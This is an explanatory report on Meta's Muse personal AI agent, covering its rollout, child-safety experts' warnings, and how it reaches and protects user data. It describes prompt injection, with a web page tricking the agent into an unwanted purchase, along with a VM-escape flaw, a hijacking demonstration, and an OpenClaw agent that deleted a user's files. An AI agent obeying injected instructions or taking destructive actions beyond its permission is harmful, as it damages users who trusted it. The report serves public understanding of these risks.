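# The child safety warning over Meta's Muse AI assistant

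## What is Meta's Muse, and how did it spread?

Muse is a personal AI agent, a program that does tasks for its user, such as sending email, booking travel and buying goods. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and offers it only to people aged 18 and over. On 13 November, the technology site TechRadar reported that AI experts and campaigners for children's digital safety saw severe risks in it for children and teenagers. They were also concerned about Muse Charm, a palm-sized keychain device for talking to Muse that Meta announced in September.

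### Chatbots and agents

Most people who have used AI have used a chatbot. If you ask one to help with a dinner for six friends, it will suggest a menu, write a shopping list and perhaps draft an invitation, all as text. You still have to find a free evening, email the invitation, buy the food and chase the replies.

Muse is an agent, so it can also handle errands for the user. In its launch post, Meta gave the example of a dinner party, for which Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu, and recall friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It can open a web browser and fill out forms, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It is supposed to ask for approval before it sends an email or buys anything. It can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number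 to hide the real card details.

The Associated Press explained how AI agents work in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). An agent is basically like an ordinary program that does a job, such as launching an application. When combined with a large language model, the kind of AI that produces a chatbot's answers, it can work out the steps of a task without being told them.

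This changes the consequences of a mistake. A chatbot's bad answer stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, but an agent that makes a bad decision may already have emailed a friend. An agent also needs far more information. To plan the dinner properly, it has to read the host's calendar, contacts and email, which contain facts about people who never installed Muse, including the friend with the nut allergy and quite possibly that friend's children.

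### Muse, Muse Spark and Meta AI

Meta uses the word "Muse" in more than one name, and the names are easy to mix up. Muse is the agent, and Muse Spark is the AI model that runs it. Users never install Muse Spark by itself. Meta AI is the company's earlier chatbot, available in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Part of the confusion comes from the order of the releases. Meta released the Muse Spark model in April 2026, five months before Muse, the agent that runs on it. Holguin's *Meta starts its new Muse AI model family with Muse Spark* reports that the model was at first available only through the Meta AI app and website. The same model has therefore powered both a chatbot and an agent. Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Wang, the company's AI chief, said the update would help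 prepare the way for personal agents. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

Other Meta releases share the Muse name but are not the agent. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, listed an earlier release called Muse Glimmer. In October, Meta introduced two models for complex work such as legal tasks and financial analysis, which webindia123's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models to advance personal superintelligence push* (2026) identified as Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Google's rival agent, Gemini Spark, is unrelated to Muse Spark. These distinctions matter for the child safety question because much of the evidence on how Meta's AI has treated minors concerns its earlier chatbots and applies to Muse only by analogy.

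### The launch

On 8 September, people in the US could use Muse through an iPhone or Android app, the website muse.ai, or WhatsApp, where they message it as they would a friend. Meta said support for its smart glasses would come soon. Each user's Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, called the Secure VM, and a separate program called Sentinel checks what it tries to do online.

The basic version of Muse is free. Meta charges $20 or $100 a month for heavier use, a company spokesperson told Katie Paul of Reuters. Alexandr Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users". The subscriptions help cover the cost of computing for the rest.

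Muse has a smiling, fuzzy mascot named Jolly, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates.

Meta said Muse could help with everyday tasks involving schedules, shopping, email and travel, and with more ambitious goals: a yearlong exercise plan, a new business, or a better price for a used car. In a message reported by The National (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, promised an agent that "works 24/7 to get things done for you". According to the same article, Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, gave an assurance that Muse was safe, secure and private, but critics had faulted Meta's previous products on those points. Less than two weeks earlier, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a multistate lawsuit over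 harm to consumers from social media, according to NDTV, which cited TechCrunch.

Meta also pitched Muse as an agent "built for everyone", with no learning curve and no need for technical experience. That is a sensible aim for a consumer product. But most twelve-year-olds can also use software that simple, so the 18-and-over rule depends on how well Meta can tell a child from an adult.

### Why Meta built it

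Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral and that OpenAI now owns. OpenClaw connects a person's programs and devices and acts on them with much less human involvement than a chatbot needs. SiliconANGLE described Muse as a direct competitor to OpenClaw and similar agents such as NanoClaw, all of which take instructions through a messaging app.

On 5 May 2026, Juby Babu of Reuters summarized two reports about the project. The Financial Times reported that Meta staff were testing an assistant that ran on Muse Spark and was meant to resemble OpenClaw. The Information, a technology news site, said Meta was training an agent codenamed Hatch and hoped to finish internal testing by the end of June. The site's later article, *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks*, described Hatch as Meta's consumer version of OpenClaw. At the launch in September,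 Paul reported that Hatch was Meta's internal name for Muse.

Vishal Shah, a vice president for AI products at Meta, told Paul that the company had held Muse back in April to make it more secure, and that the extra work had brought it up to "the minimum bar" for public release. He conceded that nobody could rule out mistakes. Meta's Summer Yue had already drawn wide attention with her account of an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Axios mentioned the incident in its coverage of Muse's launch.

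Muse is part of a larger ambition that Zuckerberg calls "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works for each individual. He described it in a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, which critics derided as fantastical, according to the AP. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that Wang leads, is responsible for the work. Wang and Zuckerberg staffed it by offering researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Fortune, 2026).

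Meta forecast that it would spend more than $130 billion in 2026 on AI chips and other infrastructure, Paul reported, and it wants that spending to produce revenue besides advertising. Reuters described Muse as the centerpiece of a plan to bring in billions of dollars from AI. Muse carries no advertisements. Wang told Axios that the company was looking at commerce as a further source of income, but gave no details. Muse already shops for its users, so it is an obvious place to try this.

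### Rollout and downloads

Muse expanded first to Canada, ten days after its US launch. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) quotes Meta's post on X from 18 September: "Made it to Canada. Where to next?" *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports that by the end of September Meta had also added Muse for Small Business there, which links the agent to shop and bookkeeping software such as Shopify and QuickBooks. Britain followed in November. By the 24th, *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (Manga, 2026) was introducing British readers to the agent, which they could already use.

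In early October, some people in India found a Muse icon in Instagram's share section, but when they tapped to get the app, they saw a message that it was not available in their country, according to Kapoor's *Meta Muse not available in India* (2026). A later report, Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026), gave rumored monthly prices of ₹1,799 for a plan called Power and ₹8,999 for one called Max. Meta had confirmed neither the prices nor a launch date, and Indians could only join a waiting list. Muse was then available in four countries, according to the newspaper.

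One reason Muse could spread so fast, as the stray icon suggests, is that Meta can promote it inside apps that people already have open. Instagram accepts members from age 13, but Muse users must be at least 18.

The largest expansion so far came on 7 December, when Meta launched Muse in the European Union. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) advertised it with a ski weekend in the French Alps and handmade gifts from Berlin. Schock (2026), in *Meta Muse*, reported that the age limit stayed at 18 and that users could again choose between the app, the website and WhatsApp. Schock also wrote that the European Commission had confirmed in late November that Meta had told it of the launch, which is not the same as approving it. That day, Levytam (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU*, found the app in Apple's store in Germany, France and Italy. Meta had not yet confirmed subscription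 prices for the region, or which countries would get every feature, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026).

Reuters reported the latest download figure on 18 November, before the EU launch. It put the total at more than 10 million since September and ranked Muse among the fastest-growing apps on record. Downloads had passed 900,000 in the first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of a WIRED review. The total averages about a million a week over a little more than ten weeks, so downloads continued at roughly their first-week pace.

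Downloads are a rough measure of use, though. Some people install an app and never open it again, and others may talk to Muse only in WhatsApp, without downloading the app. The total also isn't broken down by age, so it doesn't show how many users, if any, are minors.

It does show how far Meta still has to go commercially. If one download in twenty led to a $20 monthly subscription, ten million downloads would yield about $120 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Meta expects to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. To earn billions, Muse needs many more users, a cut of what they buy, or both. Meta therefore has a strong incentive to put Muse in front of as many people as it can.

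### Main events, September to December 2026

- 8 September: Meta launches Muse in the US for people aged 18 and over.
- 18 September: Muse becomes available in Canada.
- 23 September: Meta announces Muse Charm.
- 29 September: Meta adds Muse for Small Business in Canada.
- 13 November: TechRadar publishes the experts' warning about children and teenagers.
- 18 November: Reuters reports privacy mishaps that Meta employees described in internal posts, and more than 10 million downloads.
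- By 24 November: Muse is available in the UK.
- Late November: The European Commission confirms that Meta has told it of the coming EU launch.
- 7 December: Meta launches Muse in the EU.

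## What did the child safety experts say, and how did Meta answer?

AI experts and campaigners warned TechRadar that Muse and Muse Charm "create severe risks for children and teenagers". Their concerns were that the product looks like a toy despite its adults-only label, and that its microphones pick up what happens nearby. Meta has said that Muse is for adults and is secure and private, but it said this at the launch, two months before the warning, so it wasn't replying to these experts.

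Chiara Castro's TechRadar feature, *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, appeared on 13 November 2026. She reported that Muse had by then reached Japan and Singapore as well as North America. Her opening attributes the warning to the experts and campaigners as a group. Two organizations had already raised similar concerns under their own names in September: Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the marketing of technology to children, and The White Hatter, a Canadian group that teaches online safety to schools and parents.

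The phrase "surveillance trap" is part of a question in the headline. In the line below, TechRadar credits experts with a similar charge, that Muse looks like a toy but "acts like a spy". Other writers had already linked cuteness to spying. On 29 September, Bode (2026) wrote in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess* that mass surveillance "has never been more adorable". A week later, the technology site Futurism published Wilkins (2026), *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*. Both writers were worried about everybody's privacy, whereas Castro's feature is about children.

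The warning is expert opinion given in interviews, and it is partly a forecast because Muse Charm was not yet on sale. Specialists can often spot a bad design before it hurts anybody, but their opinion is not evidence of how many children use Muse or what has happened to them.

### The cuddly design

Castro calls the design "cuddly" and "disarming", which are two separate complaints. A cuddly product may attract children, and a disarming one may lead them to trust it too much. If Meta could keep every child out, the attraction would hardly matter, but misplaced trust would still be a problem for adults.

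*A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, a Fortune article about AI mascots (Sataua, 2026), quotes Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, on how the trust might arise. He said that if an agent's character is cute and friendly, people may infer that the agent itself is "approachable, safe, trustworthy, easy to use", even before they have much experience of its work. This is a poor inference, because Jolly's appearance has no bearing on whether Muse will email the wrong person. Joseph was speaking about consumers in general, so the child safety argument also depends on children making this mistake more readily than adults, or suffering more from it.

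Meta also had a reason unrelated to children for wanting a cute mascot, because many adults are afraid of AI. InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, described a survey of 1,300 consumers that the polling company Morning Consult ran for the newspaper. More than half agreed that AI was an existential threat to society, and almost 70% were concerned that it could replace people at work. Allen Adamson, a branding consultant, said it was hard to be afraid of something cute and easier to trust something friendly.

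Adults are wary of AI agents. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cited, 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details, and only 31% would let an AI agent do their shopping even if it knew their taste. A company whose agent shops for people has a reason to want to change that. Ed Zitron, a public relations executive and prominent critic of the AI industry, told Sataua that the mascots were "entirely marketing".

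Some of the advertising fits this explanation. InternetUA reports that in Meta's online ads, Jolly wears a headband and tracksuit to help with a workout, or headphones to shop online. These are mostly adult activities. But Jolly also appears on billboards and in television commercials, which children see too, and a life-size Jolly danced with the audience at Meta's September conference. *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026) quoted the Journal's comparison to the Jolly Green Giant, the mascot of a brand of canned vegetables. The newspaper suggested that if the giant "could get kids to eat their vegetables", a cute character might win over people who distrust AI. The example is telling because the giant was meant to appeal to children.

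On 30 September, Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, asked the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and state attorneys general to investigate Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI had unveiled agents called Dots, with cartoon characters of their own, the day before. Golin wanted to know whether the companies were "deliberately trying to get kids hooked on AI agents at a young age", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*.

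The word "deliberately" makes this much harder to prove, because it would take evidence that Meta's staff intended to attract children, such as design briefs, market research or internal messages. Showing that Jolly creates a risk would only take evidence that children are drawn to Jolly and can get to Muse. Regulators can demand Meta's internal documents and campaigners can't, so it made sense to ask for an investigation, though the request isn't evidence that documents showing intent exist.

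### Microphones and ambient recording

Castro's second concern is "always-on microphones and ambient recording". Ambient recording means capturing the surrounding sound continuously, without a command for each recording. This objection applies most clearly to Muse Charm, which has a camera and a microphone, according to *Meta's Muse Charm has everyone captivated with its Tamagotchi style* (Diaz, 2026). The strength of the objection depends largely on how much of the time the finished device would listen.

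If it does record continuously, somebody who carries it all day will record children in kitchens, in cars and at school events. The children have not agreed to this, and the younger ones could not meaningfully agree. They may not notice that they are being recorded. Most children know that a phone can record them, but a cartoon face on a key ring gives them less reason to be careful about what they say.

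This argument applies even if no child uses Muse. Even a perfect age check wouldn't stop a father's Muse Charm from recording his daughters when he leaves it on the breakfast table, because he is an adult using it as Meta intends.

The app poses a milder form of the same problem through its user's messages and calendar. Wilkins made this point in October, when he said the version already on sale carried privacy risks for "anybody on the periphery of its users' lives". He meant friends and family, and many users' families include children.

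### An adult label on a toy-like product

Castro writes that Meta "officially brands Muse AI as an 18+ productivity assistant", but that it looks more like "a customizable toy". The argument seems to be that children respond to how a product looks and pay little attention to its label, so Meta should expect them to want Muse because it looks made for them.

This shows only that children may want Muse. Many things made for adults look playful. Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, compared Jolly to a Labubu, a collectible monster doll, and many Labubu collectors are adults. The Tamagotchi, the virtual pet that gives Muse Charm its nickname, dates from the 1990s, so it appeals partly to people now in their thirties and forties. The label fails only if children can also get past it, which depends on how Meta checks ages.

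Fairplay had made much the same argument against another company. Its *Disney Betrays Kids with OpenAI Deal Child Advocacy Group Says* (2025) condemned an agreement that let Sora, OpenAI's video platform, use more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Golin said that OpenAI claimed to prohibit children from using Sora but was "luring young kids to their platform using some of their favorite characters".

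The argument was stronger in that case because Mickey Mouse and the cast of *Toy Story* already had millions of young fans. Meta introduced Jolly only in September 2026, with no films or cartoons behind it, but is trying to make the character famous. Alexandr Wang has posted Jolly memes, and Spotify and GitHub drew their own versions of Jolly to announce that their services work with Muse. Joseph compared launching a mascot to "launching a celebrity into popular culture". If Meta succeeds, Jolly could soon have young fans too.

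The label may also affect whether retailers sell the device. Ten days after the TechRadar feature, Fairplay announced a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reports that more than 150 groups and experts from six continents backed the letter. If the retailers agreed, they would have to decide what counts as a toy. Muse Charm might well be exempt, because Meta presents Muse as a productivity assistant for adults. Parents who think of it as a modern Tamagotchi could then still buy it for a ten-year-old.

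### Emotional attachment

The White Hatter's *Meta’s New AI “Muse Charm”* (2026), a guide for parents, came out on 24 September, the day after Meta announced the device. It describes a future of portable AI companions "that can see, hear, remember, and respond", and discusses privacy, emotional attachment and whether children are developmentally ready for them.

The worry is that an AI device on a teenager's school bag is always there, whereas they have to decide to open a chatbot on a phone. Because Muse remembers earlier conversations, it can also seem to know its owner. A lonely fourteen-year-old might start telling it things they would otherwise have told a friend. The guide assumes that some young people will end up with a Muse Charm despite Meta's age limit.

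Joseph saw the same tendency in adults. He told Sataua that people may treat an agent with a friendly character "less like software and more like a companion or assistant". A teenager who treats Muse as an assistant might ask it to find a bus timetable, while one who treats it as a companion might ask whether to make up with a friend.

In April, Fairplay accused Meta of encouraging this kind of attachment to its earlier chatbot. In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask Meta AI About* (2026), Golin said the main function of Meta's chatbots was to get young people to spend more time on the platform by encouraging "unhealthy emotional connections to bots".

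That accusation fits Muse less well. Meta benefits when people spend more time on Instagram because it can show them more advertisements, but Muse carries none. An agent that does its errands well should also need less of its user's attention. Meta could still profit from attachment in other ways, since people who are fond of their agent, and have given it a name and a face, will probably be slower to cancel a subscription or move to a rival. For now, the concern about attachment is based on what Muse Charm might become and on the record of Meta's chatbots.

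### Objections to Meta as a company

Some of the criticism would apply to almost anything Meta made. Castro wrote that the new products are "triggering familiar red flags" and noted that Meta is already at the center of people's online social lives. Dellinger warned that the public risked letting the company "chibi-wash its image", a reference to chibi, a Japanese style of drawing characters as small and childlike. He described Meta as perhaps the most notorious exploiter of personal data and thought Jolly was helping people forget that.

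The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group that works on consumer privacy in general, made a related complaint in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*. Child safety groups are more concerned with who has to protect children. When Meta let parents see which topics their teenagers discussed with Meta AI, Golin said the company was "once again putting the burden on parents" when it should have built a safe product to begin with.

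These arguments rest on Meta's track record. They carry some weight because users can't see most of what happens on Meta's servers and have to trust the company about much of it. A company that has broken that trust before should expect harder questions. But a bad record doesn't show how Muse works, and it would count equally against a Meta product without a microphone or mascot. The complaint about mascots isn't specific to Meta either, since Golin's request for an investigation also covered OpenAI.

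### How Meta's position meets the objections

Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), calls Muse "a secure, private personal AI agent". With this description and the age limit, Meta can answer some of the objections, but not all of them.

Meta's age limit is clear and directly addresses the suggestion that Muse is meant for children. How much protection it gives depends on enforcement, and it doesn't protect the child at the breakfast table, who isn't a user.

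Meta only partly answers the charge of surveillance by saying that Muse is secure and private. Meta's safeguards, the Secure VM and Sentinel, can help keep outsiders away from a user's data and stop Muse from doing things the user didn't want, but they don't give the people around the user any say in what Muse learns about them.

Fortune asked Meta how it designed Jolly, but the company did not answer, Sataua reported. OpenAI did explain its Dots, saying that its designers wanted characters that were approachable and wouldn't get in the way of work, and that different names and appearances help people tell several agents apart. Users can also skip the character. Meta's silence leaves Golin's suspicion unanswered, but it proves little, because companies often ignore journalists' questions and Meta may have equally ordinary reasons for Jolly's design.

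Meta's reliance on the age limit also makes it harder to help children who get past it. Parental controls, such as the one for Meta AI, work only if the company knows that a user is a teenager. If Meta takes a fourteen-year-old for an adult, it has no reason to offer parents any controls.

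## What data can Muse reach, and what limits its use?

Muse can reach nearly every account that its user connects, including email, payments, health data and smart home devices. Users decide what it may do with each one, and Sentinel checks its outgoing actions against those decisions. These limits mostly apply to Muse itself. Meta can still technically look inside the Secure VM that holds the data, and it can train its AI models on users' conversations unless they opt out. The planned Confidential VM would prevent Meta from looking inside, but there was no sign of its release by 7 December.

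### What users can connect

Muse learns about people largely through connected services, the outside accounts that a user lets it read or act on. Forkast, citing TechCrunch, listed email, payments, calendars, health data, smart home devices, shopping, dining, music and events. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) adds that users can connect a car and Meta's own apps, such as Instagram and Facebook. Tarek Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the post is good evidence of how Meta designed Muse, but not an independent test of whether the design works.

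Meta worked with the companies that run these services to build the first links to them, which it calls connectors. Muse can also write its own connectors for other services that let programs link to them. Where no connector exists, Muse may still be able to use a service's website through its browser, as GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) pointed out. A parent could presumably have it log in to a school's website this way, even if the school had never dealt with Meta.

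Most parents' accounts are full of information about their children. A family calendar lists dental appointments and swimming lessons, and a smart lock may record when a child gets home from school. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that security researchers found the Muse app extracted information about users' contacts.

### Permission to read and permission to act

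Users can let Muse read an account without letting it change anything there. With email, for example, they can let it only read messages or also send replies. Axios reported that users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A father planning a birthday party could let Muse use his calendar only until Saturday.

GeekRadar noted that this works only where the other company supports it. If a service offers programs only full access or none, the user presumably has to choose between those two.

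With permission to act, Muse can place a wrong order or send an embarrassing email, which the user will probably notice. A mistake with permission to read is harder to spot. If a mother connects her inbox so that Muse can find a flight confirmation, Muse can also reach the messages from her son's school counselor. She can disconnect the account later, but she can't be sure what Muse has already read and remembered.

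The scope of a permission matters more for an agent like Muse than for a chatbot, because Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) gives the example of calling customer service on a user's behalf. The user may not be watching when this happens, so they have to rely mostly on the limits they set beforehand.

### One purchase, step by step

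Suppose a mother has connected her email to Muse and set up a way to pay. She asks it to buy her daughter a raincoat for a school trip on Friday.

When a user types a message in the Muse app, the app connects directly to that user's Secure VM over a protected link. The VM stores the conversation. The user can read it, and other users' agents should have no way to reach it, but Meta could technically access it.

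Muse searches her email and finds the school's packing list and an old order that gives her daughter's size. The Muse Spark model then works out what to buy and where, but it doesn't necessarily run on her VM. *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese analysis from XenoSpectrum, examined a machine with two virtual processors and about 8 gigabytes of memory, roughly the power of a modest laptop. It explained that both the model and the browser may run elsewhere, on systems that Meta provides for all users.

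Some of her information therefore leaves the VM dedicated to her at this point, probably including her request and the relevant parts of the emails. Sheasha wrote that Muse sends out "limited data" so that the model can produce answers, and for telemetry (technical reports on how the software is running). Separate safety programs also inspect what goes into the model and what comes back.

Muse opens the shop's website in its browser, which she can watch. Meta divides the VM into two areas, and Muse works in the one where it handles web pages and emails that may be malicious. The other holds passwords and more sensitive data. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, Muse handles stand-in codes instead of real passwords and card details. A fake shop might still trick Muse, but it would have no real password to give away. The real shop can see the visit, the account and the raincoat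 in the basket.

Before the order goes out, Sentinel compares it with the permissions she has given. It can allow the order, block it or ask her. Sentinel runs on the same VM as Muse, but Meta keeps them separate so that Muse can't overrule it. Muse also keeps an audit trail, a list of everything it has done and plans to do. She can read this list, and presumably so could anyone else who got into the VM.

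Buying something counts as a sensitive action, so the user gets an approval request on her phone. The request reaches her without passing through the AI model. This matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys instructions contained in text it reads. If a web page had tricked Muse into ordering a $900 phone, Muse couldn't disguise the request as one for a $30 raincoat.

Once she agrees to pay, Stripe's Link service generates a card number that works only once. Stripe can see the payment and has her real card details. The shop gets only the temporary number, so a thief who later stole it from the shop's records couldn't use it. But the shop still needs her name and address, and it can infer that a child of a certain size probably lives there. Its confirmation email goes to her inbox, where Muse can read it.

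The design protects the mother's money well but does less to limit how far the information spreads. By the end, Meta's systems, Stripe and the shop each hold some of it. Muse used details including her daughter's size and the date of the trip, but no step required the daughter's consent. Her consent wouldn't have been required if the mother had bought the raincoat herself either, but the school's email would then have stayed in the mother's inbox.

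### Why more approval requests can weaken safety

Muse asks the user before taking sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized. It doesn't ask before every step because people who get too many requests may stop reading them, a risk Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of.

Some evidence for this concern comes from Anthropic, which found that the more permission requests users of its programming agent, Claude Code, saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Users approved roughly 93% of requests, though that figure alone could just mean that most of them were reasonable. A Muse user who has approved many ordinary grocery orders may not notice that the next one is going to her old address.

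Asking less often also creates a problem, because the system then has to judge which actions are low-risk. Even a seemingly harmless action, such as adding a child's medical appointment to a calendar, might reveal the appointment to twenty other families if they share the calendar for a soccer team.

Anthropic has put most of its effort into containment, which means limiting what an agent can do so that less depends on someone spotting a mistake. The Secure VM and narrow permissions follow the same principle. Containment isn't foolproof either, and Anthropic reported that many of its most surprising security failures involved it.

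An approval also shows only that somebody pressed a button. A ten-year-old playing with his father's unlocked phone may be able to approve a request when it appears, unless the app or the payment service asks for a fingerprint or a face scan. He wouldn't need his own account or have to lie about his age.

### What the Secure VM doesn't prevent

The "Secure VM" mainly keeps each user's agent separate from everyone else's and limits the damage if something goes wrong. Meta runs the machine and could technically look inside, as SiliconANGLE reported, even though the name may suggest that only the user can. David Singleton, who leads engineering for consumer products at Meta's AI lab, has said that company policy forbids such access.

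A policy protects data less than a technical barrier that Meta can't bypass. Meta can change its policy, an employee can break it, and a court can order the company to hand over data it can read. Most online services, including ordinary email providers, have the same weakness, but Muse can combine more kinds of data. An email provider may know about a family's travel plans, and a pharmacy may know about their prescriptions. Few companies can see both, along with the family's calendar and thermostat.

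Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several weaknesses in the isolation of the virtual machines (VMs) in the weeks before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The problem was serious enough to be escalated to Zuckerberg, and staff worked nights and weekends on it.

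According to an internal post, this work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after people had started connecting their accounts. An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

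Koebler described what an attacker could have done, not an actual theft of data, and noted that a rush of security work before a big launch is not unusual. It's also a good sign that Meta found these problems itself. The company offers outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting the most serious flaws, its highest bounty. Still, the source's account makes it harder to accept at face value Vishal Shah's statement that the earlier delay had brought Muse up to the minimum standard for release.

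The Secure VM also can't protect users from problems on their own devices. In September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that a malicious program already on a person's Mac could take control of their Muse through a flaw in the Mac app. In his demonstration, he located a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the flaw within a day, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). The danger is limited because the attack needed a computer that was already infected, but family computers aren't always well maintained.

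Sentinel checks whether the user has allowed an action, not whether the action is wise. If Muse drafts an email to a teacher that mixes up two siblings and the user approves it without reading closely, the teacher gets the wrong information even though every safeguard has worked as Meta intended. Sheasha acknowledged that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but he expected the safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging.

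### Training on conversations

Training an AI model means building or improving it with large amounts of text and other data. Meta can use conversations with Muse for this unless the user opts out. The setting that allows it is on by default in the standard Secure VM, and users can turn it off under "Data controls" in the settings. According to Meta's help page, as reported by GeekRadar, opting out also covers earlier conversations, but only for future development. This would help people who discover the setting late, though it doesn't undo what a finished model has already learned.

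Meta makes an exception for interactions that contain private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages, and doesn't train its models on them. In the raincoat example, this should exclude the part of the conversation that drew on the school's email. But if the mother had typed in her daughter's name, size and school herself, the exception probably wouldn't have applied, because the conversation would not have included a private message.

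The default matters because many people never change their settings. Fried (2026) observed in *Meta's new motto* that customers still had to "pay close attention" to limit what they shared with Meta. A fifteen-year-old who got past the age check would start with the training option on, like any adult. If a mother talks to Muse about her child, the child has no setting to change.

Some of Muse's new privacy measures don't cover people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or its own app, according to Fried. A mother using Muse could therefore have different protections from her teenage son using Meta AI in Instagram.

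### Human reviewers and identifying details

Technology companies often have people read or listen to a sample of what users say to their AI products, partly to find errors. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) stated that the company used automated technology and people to review interactions with its AI features. Meta published this three years before Muse came out, so it describes the company's past practice and doesn't establish that anyone reads conversations with Muse.

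Meta gives more detail in its privacy notice for Meta AI on Quest, its virtual reality headset. The company says that trained staff review stored voice recordings and transcripts, under controls that limit them to what the task requires. It changes the pitch of the recordings so that reviewers are less likely to recognize a voice.

This helps if the reviewer knows the speaker, but it doesn't hide what the person says. If a girl tells the headset her name and which bus she takes home, those details identify her even when the pitch of her voice has been changed.

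Muse shares "anonymized insights" across its system, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Booth, 2026), which drew on the agent's internal instructions. As with any anonymized text, how much this protects people depends on the insight. "Parents often buy rain gear the week before a school trip" identifies nobody, but a note about a boy with a rare illness in a small town could identify him to his neighbors even without his name.

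### How long Meta keeps the data

Muse is supposed to remember things, and would be much less helpful if it didn't. XenoSpectrum reported that files stay in a user's storage even though the same virtual machine doesn't run all the time. The machine it described had 100 gigabytes of storage, enough for many years of ordinary email.

Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things and can disconnect a service at any time. Meta promised both in its launch announcement, but gave no fixed period after which it automatically deletes data. GeekRadar noted that saved conversations have their own controls, separate from those for connected accounts and training. Turning off training therefore doesn't delete anything, and a user who disconnects an email account may still have saved conversations about its contents.

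Telling Muse to forget a fact may also leave that fact in the accounts Muse can read. Suppose a father tells Muse to forget that his daughter takes medication for anxiety. The pharmacy's email is still in his inbox, and if Muse can still read it, it could presumably learn the same fact again. To prevent that, he would also have to delete the email or disconnect the account.

Meta's rules for other products give some idea of its usual practice. It keeps voice recordings from the Quest headset for up to a year, and deletes those from accidental activations within 90 days. Meta sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps some technical data from the Meta AI app. It decides case by case how long it needs the data to run its products, meet legal obligations or protect its interests. This policy lets Meta keep data for good reasons, such as investigating fraud, but users can't tell from it when their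 information will be deleted.

### Advertising and sales

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but it says Muse doesn't share a person's conversations or the data in their VM with its ad systems. If so, a man who asks Muse about hair loss shouldn't see ads for hair transplants on Instagram as a result.

The promise covers what is in the conversation and the VM, but not records that other companies create when Muse acts for its user. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure how well their ads work. If the shop that sold the raincoat did so, Meta's ad systems might receive a record of the purchase from the shop, just as they might if the mother had bought it herself.

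Meta's general privacy policy also says that it uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize those features. ConductAtlas, which analyzes company policies, quoted a passage covering AI features that "perform actions" and messages that "you or others exchange" with them. Meta can therefore use data for other purposes even if it keeps that data out of advertising. Personalizing an assistant is different from choosing advertisements, though, and an agent that couldn't learn its user's tastes would be of little use.

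Zuckerberg instead expects Meta to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions", according to Fried. This gives Meta less reason to study its users for advertisers, but a new reason to want Muse to buy things. For example, Meta would earn no fee if Muse told a user that her son didn't need new soccer cleats.

Meta hasn't said that fees will affect Muse's advice, and users would probably leave if they noticed that fees did. Still, the word "agent" may give people a false sense of security. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, warned in October that the word could suggest the program has a duty to act in its user's best interest. Human agents, such as lawyers and brokers, often have this duty.

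### What the Confidential VM would change

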